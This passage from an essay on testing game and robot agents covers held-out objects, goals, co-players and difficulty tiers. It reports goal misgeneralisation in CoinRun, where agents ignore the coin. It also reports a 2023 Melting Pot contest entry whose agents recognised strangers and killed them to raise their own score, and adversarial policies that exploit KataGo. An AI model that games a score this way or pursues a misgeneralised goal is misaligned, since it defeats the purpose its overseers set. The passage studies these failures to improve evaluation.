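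Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of raw pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance. Recognising an object in a new colour and coping with new behaviour are therefore separate abilities, and a single "novel object" score would combine them.

### Small changes to robot tasks

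A familiar test can hide such weaknesses, as happened with LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The agents are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven factors one at a time. The table gives the success rates of two leading models of the time.

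| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise in the image | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |

One of these factors combines two changes. Fei and colleagues found that several models, including π0, performed well with extra objects but much worse when the target object was in a new place. A designer who measured only the combined factor would have missed this difference.

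*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how success changed as the target object was moved farther from its usual position. Beyond 0.2 units, π0 and an earlier version of OpenVLA never succeeded, and the robot arm reached for the object's old position. The stronger π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official LIBERO-PRO procedure, which scores each kind of change separately, with 200 attempts for each group of tasks.

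After testing single changes, a designer can find out whether two of them make each other worse. Let s(0,0) be the success rate with neither change, s(1,0) and s(0,1) the rates with one change each, and s(1,1) the rate with both. Fei and colleagues use a covariance that is negative exactly when

s(1,1) < s(1,0) × s(0,1) / s(0,0).

Suppose an agent collects berries in 90% of ordinary levels, 60% of levels with blue berries, and 75% of levels where the berries have moved. The formula predicts 60 × 75 / 90 = 50% for blue berries in new places. A result of 30% would suggest that the agent had been using position to make up for the unfamiliar colour, or colour to make up for the unfamiliar position. A result of 47% would be harder to interpret, because it is below the formula's 50% but above the 45% predicted by subtracting both losses (30 and 15 points) from 90%. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT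 with six kinds of change and found that it consistently did worse on pairs of changes than the formula predicts.

Newer models are much more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model trained on the standard demonstrations that succeeded in 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks. It succeeded in 96.2% of tasks with new starting poses, the change that lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0 most. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain a problem.

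Training on the changes can also raise the score. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with varied conditions, and its success with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. New camera positions are no longer out-of-distribution for the model after that training, so only the first figure measures out-of-distribution performance.

### Removing and swapping cues

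An agent can identify an unfamiliar object from something else on the screen, as Lumine did from the floating names in Genshin Impact. A colour code, such as a yellow outline around everything edible, can also identify the object, as can an instruction that describes it. A designer can measure how much the agent depends on a cue by removing it and, in a separate test, by attaching it to the wrong object.

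Suppose the blue berries are labeled "healing berry". If the agent stops eating them when the label disappears, it needed the label. If it tries to eat a boulder with that label, it trusts the label more than the object's appearance. If neither change affects its behavior, it was probably ignoring the label. Since a missing label also makes the screen look unusual, the designer should include a version with an uninformative label, such as "item 7".

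On LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT seemed robust to reworded instructions because it was mostly ignoring them. Rewording reduced its success by only about 16 points, and that test alone could have suggested that the model understood language well. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction entirely, success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they changed the target, for example by asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the model usually still went for the original object.

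Zhou and colleagues found similar behaviour when they replaced an instruction with random letters. They also removed the target object, and the arm closed on the empty space where the object normally stood. The arrangement of objects had probably been enough to identify the task in training, so the model rarely had to use the instruction or detect the target.

A good score with reworded instructions can also come from a part of the system other than the network that chooses actions. In the robot described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a planner breaks the instruction into steps, and the network that moves the arm never receives the new wording, so the score measures how well the planner interprets language.

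### The moved coin

An agent can also learn the wrong goal if two things always occur together in training. In the original CoinRun, the coin is the only source of reward and is always at the far right, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that just runs right would get the same score, even on thousands of new levels.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning on generated levels with the coin in its usual place beside the right-hand wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

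Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition requires that the agent's reward be low and that its behaviour be more probable under a model of an agent pursuing some goal than under a model of a policy with no goal. They calculated this comparison for a small grid world, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. A designer can approximate it by counting separately how often the agent gets the coin, reaches the end without it, or does neither.

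The first of these counts needs a baseline, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agent missed it only slightly less often. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, 59% could look like moderate success at seeking coins, but even the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

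The agents could learn the right goal. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, they missed far fewer coins in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level. The original training levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had instead learned to move right or to move to the wall beside the coin. They made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which suggests it had learned to move right.

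They found similar problems in other games. In one maze game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test reversed this ratio, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Changing the number of objects, as in Crafter, can therefore reveal a wrong goal as well as a lack of skill.

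Some tests have no single correct answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training determined whether the goal was "yellow" or "line", so the result shows which feature the agent relied on, but not that it made a mistake. A scored tier needs a goal that the training levels or the instruction make clear. A written instruction could make the goal clear here, if the agent uses it.

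Before choosing test levels, a designer can list every feature that always accompanies the reward in training, such as a position, colour or sound. For each feature, the test set needs some levels with the feature but no reward, and some with the reward but not the feature.

### Noticing a change

An agent that meets harmful red berries should notice that something is different and then change its plan. Researchers have tested these two abilities in Minecraft-like worlds. In Goss, Steininger and colleagues' *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (2023), a designer can alter any part of a task during the test. In its main task, the agent makes a pogo stick by cutting down trees, crafting the wood into several items, and tapping a tree for rubber. If some trees stopped producing rubber, the agent would have to save the others for tapping.

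*NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) used this task to test whether programs can detect a change. The programs were given recordings of another agent's play and did not play themselves. Each altered episode had one of 53 changes. Most of these added an object with no effect on the task, such as a jukebox. The others affected play, for example by putting fences around trees.

The programs did badly on single images. When Feeney and colleagues set them to catch 95% of the images showing something new, even the best one raised a false alarm on 78% of normal images. When they required 80% of alarms to be correct, no program caught more than 3% of the new things.

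Results were better over whole episodes with changes that affected play. The best program combined images with the game's own data about objects and positions. It detected 75% of the altered episodes, after an average of about 13 frames, and 95% of its alarms were correct. But it raised an alarm in 22% of normal episodes. The high share of correct alarms is partly due to the test set. Judging by the published rates, about 85% of its episodes were altered. If only 10% had been altered, about 27% of the program's alarms would have been correct.

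Feeney and colleagues hid the names of new objects because a program could otherwise have passed this test just by looking for an unknown word in the game's data. A designer should do the same for any agent that reads the game's internal state.

The jukebox has no effect on the task, so an agent could make the pogo stick without noticing the jukebox, and its success would not show that it had adapted. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem in a version of Angry Birds, where the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Every solution to an altered level involves the change. *NovPhy* also pairs each altered level with a normal one that has a different solution, so repeating the shot that solved the normal level fails.

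This is a good test of whether an agent can adapt to a change but a poor test of whether it can notice one, because the agent only has to see that its usual shot no longer works. Gamage and colleagues suggest testing for noticing on separate levels where the old solution still works. They combined eight kinds of change with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling. This design can show whether an agent struggles with a particular kind of change or a particular situation. People did far better than the 11 agents, and the agents that adapted usually took longer than people did.

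### Rules that contradict common knowledge

Agents built on language models already have expectations about how a game will work. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules that are unfamiliar or contradict those expectations. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. An agent plays each game five or ten times in a row and can use what it learned in earlier attempts, though the model gets no further training.

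Comparing Kimi K3's scores with and without memory of earlier attempts shows how much it learned from experience. When it kept nothing from earlier attempts, it averaged 31.9 and barely improved from the first attempts to the last. With a complete record of them, it averaged 48.0 and its score rose by about 17 points. The 31.9 average shows what the model could do with its existing knowledge and the feedback within a single attempt.

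In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change at each attempt while the underlying rule stays the same. This tests whether the agent can apply a newly learned rule to a new case. Li and colleagues compared these games with versions that never change. Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.1 points per attempt when the game stayed the same and by 3.5 when it changed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 and 2.2 points, respectively. In the office game, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again. Some agents kept choosing the same menu position even after the menu had changed.

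The changing games are therefore a fairly direct test of generalisation, but a score on the lunch game is harder to interpret. An agent may do badly because it keeps expecting hard work to pay off, because it is slow to find any hidden rule, or because it cannot use the rule it has found. Opus 5 had this last problem in a game about a haunted inn. It correctly stated which rooms were dangerous for which guests, but gave the safe rooms to early arrivals and had none left for a later guest.

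To separate these causes, a designer could make three versions of the lunch game with the same structure. Hard work leads to promotion in the first version, and stealing lunch does in the second. The third replaces both actions with invented words, so the agent has no expectations about either. If the agent learns the third version quickly but the second slowly, it mainly has difficulty giving up what it already believes. If it learns both slowly, it probably has trouble discovering rules in general. Asking the agent a few simple questions about the rule after each attempt would show whether it had found the rule but could not plan with it.

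## Holding out enemies, opponents and partners

Unlike a new map or object, a co-player responds to what the agent does. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that each player is part of the environment for all the others. A policy that works well with one set of co-players can be useless with another, even if the map and rules stay the same.

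*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how changing only the co-player can change what an agent should do. The agent and another player are each rewarded for holding either a purple or a yellow sphere. If the other player runs off with the purple sphere, the agent should fetch the yellow one. If the other player instead hunts the agent with a gadget that sends it back to its starting point, the agent should first hide or strike back.

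"Unseen" co-players can be of several kinds, which support different claims.

| Co-player | Example | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted enemy with a new attack pattern | A wolf that circles the traveller and bites from behind | The agent can respond to new behaviour that follows fixed rules |
| Opponent from a held-out population | A rival traveller trained by another team | The agent usually beats strangers of this sort |
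| Unfamiliar partner | A guide who expects the traveller to carry the torch | The agent can fit in with someone else's habits |
| Opponent trained to beat this agent | A rival that has practised against a copy of the agent | A search of this size did not find a reliable way to win |

The unseen enemies in Lumine's combat tasks belong in the first row. In the other rows, the designer must also decide whether the co-player may learn during the test. A co-player with a fixed policy reacts to the agent's moves but follows the same policy in every game, so the test is repeatable. If the co-player learns, the designer should report the results round by round, because an agent that wins the first ten games may lose the next ten.

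### Building a population

The test needs co-players that the agent has never met. Leibo and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained theirs by reinforcement learning. The designer decides how a co-player should behave, writes a reward that encourages that behaviour, and trains the co-player on it. This is easier than training an ordinary agent, because the reward can use information that players don't have, such as who has just attacked whom. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trains several simple skills and joins them with a short script. In Clean Up, where fruit stops growing if nobody cleans the river, one such co-player cleans only when others do.

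In the second step, the co-players train alongside agents likely to resemble the ones under test, so that they can cope with the tested agents later. Finally, the designer runs each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes with other co-players and rejects any that don't behave as intended.

The split should then hold out whole lineages, meaning everything that comes from one training recipe, including earlier saved versions and copies with further training. Two fighters that differ only in their random seed often learn much the same style, so practising against one prepares an agent well for the other. Seeds matter more in pure coordination games, where players only have to agree on something arbitrary, such as a colour, because two runs of the same recipe may settle on different colours. A designer can also hold out styles, for instance by excluding from training every co-player that uses ambushes,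 whoever made it.

The designer also needs to know how strong each held-out co-player is, and can measure this by having them all play the same panel of agents. The panel should have trained against every style in the test, because otherwise a co-player could seem strong only because its style is unfamiliar.

### Reading a matrix of results

The full result of such a test is a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each co-player. Suppose agents A and B each fight 100 duels against four held-out opponents. The last row gives the average for a panel that has practised against all four.

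| Wins against | Charger | Archer | Shield-bearer | Ambusher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 90% | 95% | 4% | 71% |
| Agent B | 70% | 72% | 68% | 66% | 69% |
| Panel | 55% | 50% | 52% | 54% | 53% |

Agent A has the higher average but loses 96 of its 100 duels with the ambusher. The panel found the ambusher no harder than the others, so its strength can't explain A's losses. A probably has a specific weakness against ambushes.

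The averages also depend on how many rivals of each style the designer included. With three ambushers of the same lineage instead of one, A's average would fall to 49% and B's to 68%, which reverses their order. Reporting each agent's worst result beside its average partly avoids this problem. The worst of many results is partly bad luck, though, so the designer should test that pairing again in new games before drawing conclusions from it.

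Many competitions summarise the matrix with Elo ratings, a system from chess that gives each player one number based on wins and losses. One number per player cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the high score* that many rating methods are very sensitive to such cycles because they rely on averages. A rating is a useful summary if the matrix is published with it.

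The matrix should also have columns for the co-players from training and for a copy of the agent itself. Without these columns, a reader can't tell whether the agent does worse with unfamiliar co-players or plays poorly with all of them.

### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, a benchmark by Leibo and colleagues, holds out only co-players. Its first version has 21 games and about 85 test scenarios, with two to 16 players. Developers can train agents in each game for as long as they like, but never with the co-players used in the test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the protocol assumes that agents know the game, to isolate the effect of unfamiliar individuals.

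The scenarios also vary the proportion of strangers. In "resident" mode, the agents under test are the majority and a few strangers join them. In "visitor" mode, they are the minority and may have to adopt the others' habits. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car maker, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic. A third mode has no strangers and fills every place with copies of one agent, which can show whether the agents have come to depend on a division of labour. In a game about chemical reactions, one method's agents did well in training but badly in this mode, because some had learned specialised roles that relied on other agents to fill the remaining ones.

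Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three methods, for a billion steps in each game, along with a "prosocial" version of each that shared the rewards among all the players. In Stag Hunt, where cooperation earns a high reward but is risky if others don't join in, the prosocial versions of two methods scored about as well in training as the ordinary versions. With unfamiliar players, their scores were closer to those of a random policy. They had trained only with cooperators that were learning the same habits, so players who refused to cooperate could exploit them, and the training scores could not have shown this. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

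### How a contest entry can avoid the test

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that used four of the Melting Pot games. Teams could study 22 public scenarios, including the co-players' code, and the organisers scored them on 51 held-out scenarios. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best existing baseline.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how agents in the winning entry, a set of hand-written rules for each game, recognised one another. In a game about claiming territory, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. It treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a stranger, and tried to shoot strangers within reach. In Clean Up, the agents first lined up along the west wall, then took roles based on their positions there.

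The contest was meant to measure cooperation with strangers, but the score counted only the rewards of a team's own agents. Recognising strangers and getting rid of them could therefore score higher than cooperating with them. In one recorded match, two agents from the same entry killed the only stranger and then shared the territory. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the other players badly off, especially if the teams used hand-written rules. They suggest measuring how well the strangers do as well. They also suggest ranking teams separately for each game, because the top two did very well in some of the four games and very badly in others.

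Tešić and colleagues later used a statistical model to infer what each entry was good at. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't call for cooperation. This fits the account of the winning rules, but it depends on how scenarios were labeled as needing cooperation or not, and Tešić and colleagues recommend improving those labels.

The co-players in the 51 held-out scenarios were also only partly unfamiliar. They came from the same distribution as the public ones, with changes such as the number of strangers or the mixture of styles. The public scenarios already included co-players that stop cooperating for good after one, two or three betrayals. For ten days before the final, teams could also submit agents to 12 of the held-out scenarios, see their scores and make changes, so almost a quarter of the final test had already influenced the entries, much as scores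 on the unseen tasks influenced Lumine's settings.

### Language-model agents among strangers

The next contest in the series, in 2024, tested agents built on language models in a text-based simulator called Concordia. Players haggle over fruit, choose a pub with friends, decide whether to join a strike, negotiate an alliance between two villages, or compete in a reality show. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 25 teams on 14 held-out scenarios. The average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than a standard baseline agent.

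Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the social skills it seemed to need. Needing any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. These drops show which skills make a scenario hard, but a scenario can be hard with familiar partners too.

Several teams reported much higher scores during development than in the final. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have been overfitted to the development scenarios. But the final scenarios differed in time, place, number of players and co-players, and some included co-players who offered no opportunity to cooperate. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores. To separate the effect of the co-players from that of the other changes, the organisers could have tested the new co-players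 in the development settings and the old co-players in the final settings.

All the entries had to use the same base model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams wrote only the harness. This made the contest fairer for teams with little money, but it also meant that the best entries, which played one another in the last round, differed only in their harnesses. Models often have habits of phrasing and bargaining that come from their training, and an agent might find it easier to deal with a partner that shares its habits. A test for today's agents should therefore hold out some model families as well as some harnesses.

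### XLand's held-out games and co-players

Stooke and colleagues held out places, goals and co-players together in XLand, a three-dimensional world that DeepMind built for their work. A program generates the landscape, and each player's goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a yellow sphere while out of an opponent's sight. The test set pairs 1,678 combinations of world and game with each of seven co-players, which gives 11,746 tasks. They kept these worlds and games, and others close to them, out of the training tasks.

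Five of the seven co-players were agents from earlier stages of the project, held out from training. The other two, one that does nothing and one that acts at random, also appeared in training. About 29% of the test tasks therefore have a familiar co-player, although the world and game are new. A reviewer interested in unfamiliar opponents would need the results on the other 71%.

For each goal, Stooke and colleagues scored an agent by its result against the most damaging mixture of co-players, averaged over worlds:

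performance(agent, goal) = minimum over co-players of the agent's average reward.

They then divided this by the best such result that any mixture of their existing agents had reached. Taking the minimum keeps good results against easy co-players from hiding a defeat, as they did for agent A above. They reported percentiles instead of an average so that high scores on easy goals would not hide low scores on hard ones. The final agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because they are relative to earlier agents, not perfect play.

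The final agent earned at least some reward in 95% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks in which no agent ever scored and found that they were impossible. Some required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or to put the opponent on a particular floor. In another, a rare physics fault had put the object out of reach. The agent scored in every other task. An agent can score by meeting the goal for only a moment, but the result still shows why a designer should check each task before the test. Whether a task is possible can also depend on the co-player. No agent can force an opponent to pick up a pyramid, but an opponent that tends to pick up pyramids may do so anyway.

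Stooke and colleagues also saved 13 versions of their agent, from early to late in its last stage of training, and played every pairing on 1,000 worlds. In hide and seek, later versions were better at both hiding and seeking. In a version of the game Chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, agents tended to dominate much earlier versions, but those from later in training cooperated more with copies of themselves. Averaging over opponents would have hidden this difference. The agent had never trained against these versions, but they all came from one lineage, so the results are better evidence of how its behaviour developed than of how it treats unrelated players.

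### A new partner in a new kitchen

Overcooked is a video game in which several cooks prepare and serve meals together. Researchers use simplified versions of it to study cooperation, and Melting Pot includes two of them. In one, a counter divides the kitchen so that neither side can finish a meal alone. In the other, the cooks can go everywhere, so one cook can do all the work, though more slowly.

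None of the agents that Leibo and colleagues trained did better than random in either kitchen, even with the partners they had trained with, so their results with strangers don't measure how well agents handle unfamiliar partners. In the open kitchen, even a good score could come from an agent that ignores its partner. A designer can check for this by pairing the agent with a cook who stands still. If the score hardly changes, the agent was working alone.

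A stricter test changes both the partner and the kitchen, since each change may make the other harder to handle. Suppose an agent serves ten meals with its usual partner in a familiar kitchen, eight with the same partner in a new kitchen, and seven with a new partner in the familiar kitchen. If the two losses simply added up, it would serve five meals when both are new, but it serves only two. The agent may have been using its knowledge of the kitchen to predict a new partner's actions, and its knowledge of the partner to find its way around a new kitchen.

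*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) estimates how far an agent falls short of the best possible result for each pairing of an opponent with one of 16 environments, in a laser-tag game and a racing game. The worst pairing does not necessarily combine the opponent and the environment that are hardest on average, so a designer has to test the pairings.

### Opponents trained to beat superhuman Go programs

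All the co-players so far were chosen without regard to the tested agent's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained opponents to beat one particular agent, KataGo. KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. It searches through possible continuations before each move, and it plays better the more it searches.

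The adversary began with random play and trained in games against fixed copies of KataGo. It could not read or change KataGo's neural network, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. With less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97% of games against a version with enough search to be superhuman. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million steps per move.

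The adversary beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, even though the adversary plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo fails to protect until the adversary can capture it. Wang and colleagues treat these results as evidence that they found a specific weakness in KataGo. If the adversary had also beaten everyone else, they might simply have trained a stronger player.

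The theoretical measure of such weakness is exploitability. Let u be the best average result that any opponent could get against the agent, and v the result that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

exploitability = u − v.

If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play gives each of them half the points. An adversary that wins 97% of games against KataGo therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. This is only a lower limit, because nobody can calculate the exact value for a game as large as Go. If a search finds no successful adversary, it may just have been too short or got stuck.

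### Attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had created the first by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an adversary to beat the program and then training the program to beat that adversary. By the end, the program lost only a few per cent of its games against the attacks it had trained on. They then trained new adversaries against the defended programs.

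| Defended program | New adversary | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Further trained ring attack | 4,096 steps | 65% |
| Same | Attack in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 steps | 91% |
| Trained on more attack positions, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 steps | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 steps | 42% |
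| Same | Adversary trained separately | 512 steps | 81% |

Training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns only from an opponent exactly like itself.

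Tseng and colleagues tested every adversary against every version of the program, and the full matrix of results shows patterns that a single row would miss. Each version usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds but lost to the next one, so success against known attacks did not carry over to new ones. Three versions seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them, but the last adversary in the series beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues therefore conclude that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck in training and that the three versions were no more robust than the rest.

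### Is a searched-for opponent a fair test?

KataGo's record shows that high average strength is weak evidence of robustness. KataGo has large weaknesses even though few agents are as far above human level in their game, and even though opponents in Go try to find each other's mistakes.

A defender of average scores can reply that such an opponent is far from typical. Wang and colleagues' adversary needed unrestricted access to a fixed copy of KataGo and a large amount of computation. Almost no one who plays KataGo has either. If the claim is that an agent will beat most people it plays, a sample of ordinary opponents is the right test, and one defeat by an unusual opponent is little evidence against the claim.

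This reply is sound for that claim, but the typical opponent can change once someone has found a weakness. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Online players then found variations, some of which KataGo's developer added to its training. Players would probably exploit an enemy in a popular game the same way after one of them posted a video of a winning trick. Tests should therefore score held-out populations and trained adversaries separately. They should also report what access each adversary had, how much compute it used, and whether the agent could change in response.

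### Matching enemies on strength

A held-out enemy may beat an agent because it is unfamiliar or because it is strong. In Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues trained agents called exploiters directly on individual test scenarios, so the co-players there were familiar to them. In most cases the exploiters' scores gave a rough upper limit. But in King of the Hill and a rock-paper-scissors game, exploiters sometimes did worse than agents that had never met those co-players. The exploiters struggled to learn because they lost to strong co-players from the start, whereas the other agents had trained with opponents that improved as they did.

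In many commercial games, enemies become tougher as the story goes on, so those in a held-out region are usually stronger as well as new. The effect on a fight can be larger than the numbers suggest. If the traveller never dodges, then

damage taken = (enemy's health ÷ traveller's damage per second) × enemy's damage per second.

Suppose the traveller has 100 health and deals 10 damage per second. A wolf with 100 health that deals 5 damage per second takes 10 seconds to kill and does 50 damage in that time, so the traveller wins. A giant wolf with twice the health and twice the damage rate would take 20 seconds to kill and do 200 damage, four times as much. The traveller dies even if it fights as well as before and understands the giant wolf perfectly.

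To prevent this, the designer can copy a familiar enemy and change only its behaviour. The new wolf keeps its health, damage, speed, reach and time between bites, but it circles the traveller before biting instead of lunging straight ahead. A third wolf keeps the old behaviour but has the higher numbers. Here are some possible win rates.

| | Ordinary strength | Double health and damage |
|---|---|---|
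| Familiar behaviour | 90% | 50% |
| New behaviour | 75% | 35% |

The win rate falls by 55 points between the familiar wolf and the strong new one. The other two results show that strength accounts for about 40 of those points and behaviour for 15. Without those results, the designer might have mistaken the whole drop for a failure to generalise.

Two wolves with the same numbers can still differ in difficulty. A bite from behind may be harder to dodge, even for someone who has practised against it, particularly if the wolf gives less warning. The designer should therefore have practised players, or an agent trained on both wolves, fight each wolf, and adjust the warning time until they do equally well against both.

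Trained opponents have no health setting to match, so the designer can save versions from several points in each lineage's training and choose the one whose win rate against the common panel is closest to a target. In programs that search, such as KataGo, changing the amount of search also adjusts strength, but it can change the program's weaknesses too. For example, the attack in which KataGo gives away two stones worked less well against deep search than the ring attacks did. After either adjustment, the designer should check that the opponent still has the style it was chosen for.

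## Separating unfamiliarity from difficulty

Many benchmarks have simple, hard and unseen tiers. "Simple" and "hard" describe how demanding a task is, while "unseen" describes whether the agent has met its content before. An unseen task can be simple or hard, so the three tiers don't form a single scale, though they can look like one. The table gives examples for a traveller who has trained in region M and never been to region L.

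| | Region M (familiar) | Region L (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Pick a common plant, in plain view on flat ground | Pick a plant found only in L, in plain view on flat ground |
| Hard | Pick a common plant on a cliff, among similar plants | Pick a plant found only in L, on a cliff, among similar plants |

Three-tier benchmarks often have few tasks that are both unseen and hard, or they mix those tasks with easy unseen ones, as Lumine's unseen tier seems to do.

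If all the unseen tasks are easy, the test can miss a failure. Suppose an agent scores 85% on easy familiar tasks, 60% on hard familiar tasks and 84% on easy unseen tasks. It seems to play equally well in both regions, but it might still fail almost every hard unseen task. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in Minecraft and then used it to drive a small robot car. Reinforcement learning in the game improved the car's success at finding a ball by up to 41%, but the car still often failed to reach targets at medium or long range, which a test with only nearby targets would have missed.

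The opposite error is to attribute a drop in performance to unfamiliarity when harder tasks caused it. For example, ARC-AGI-3's private games are both less familiar and harder than its public ones.

### Crossing the two dimensions

The simplest remedy is to include easy and hard tasks in both regions and report all four scores. Suppose agent A, which trained only in region M, gets these success rates.

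| | Region M | Region L | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Hard | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

A's performance drops 45 points from easy tasks in region M to hard tasks in region L, but 25 of those points are the gap between easy and hard tasks within M. Comparing tasks with the same label gives a drop of 15 points for easy tasks and 20 for hard ones. These figures still overstate the effect of unfamiliarity if L is harder for everyone, since a task labelled "easy" there may be harder than an "easy" one in M.

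SAIL-ON, a US defence research programme on how AI systems cope with novelty, used a related design. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), it had eight kinds of novelty, including new objects, rules and goals, each at easy, medium and hard levels. However, the levels describe how hard the change is to cope with, so a designer would still need to know how hard the task was before the change.

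*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes how the programme's evaluators scored an agent for the board game Monopoly. They divided the agent's win rate after a change to the game by a baseline agent's win rate before it. This measure mixes the agent's general strength with its response to the change. Suppose the baseline wins 50% of ordinary games, and a stronger agent wins 80% before the change and 60% after it. The stronger agent scores 1.2, which looks like a success even though it wins a quarter fewer games than before.

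A designer can also estimate how much harder a change makes a task before any agent plays it. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (2022) proposes comparing the set of solutions before and after the change. If 30 of 100 possible shots hit the target in an ordinary level but only 3 do in the altered one, the altered level leaves much less room for error. In tests on several changes, agents' average pass rates fell as the predicted difficulty rose.

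### How benchmarks define easy and hard

Crossing difficulty with familiarity only helps if "hard" means much the same thing in familiar and unfamiliar regions. Designers often make a task harder by changing several things at once, and some of those changes can also make it less familiar.

Minecraft Universe (MCU) is a test framework with 3,452 basic tasks, such as mining stone or hunting a sheep. In the published version of *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) give tasks a simple mode and a hard mode, which adds complications such as bad weather and distracting objects. They compared the modes on six tasks with GROOT, an agent that learned from gameplay videos and takes a video as its instruction. A vision-language model scored progress through each task from 0 to 1.

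| Task | Simple | Hard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep in a bed | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| Fight skeletons | 0.56 | 0.30 | −0.26 |
| Build a Nether portal | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Carve a pumpkin | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Make a cake | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Mine iron ore | 0.56 | 0.60 | +0.04 |

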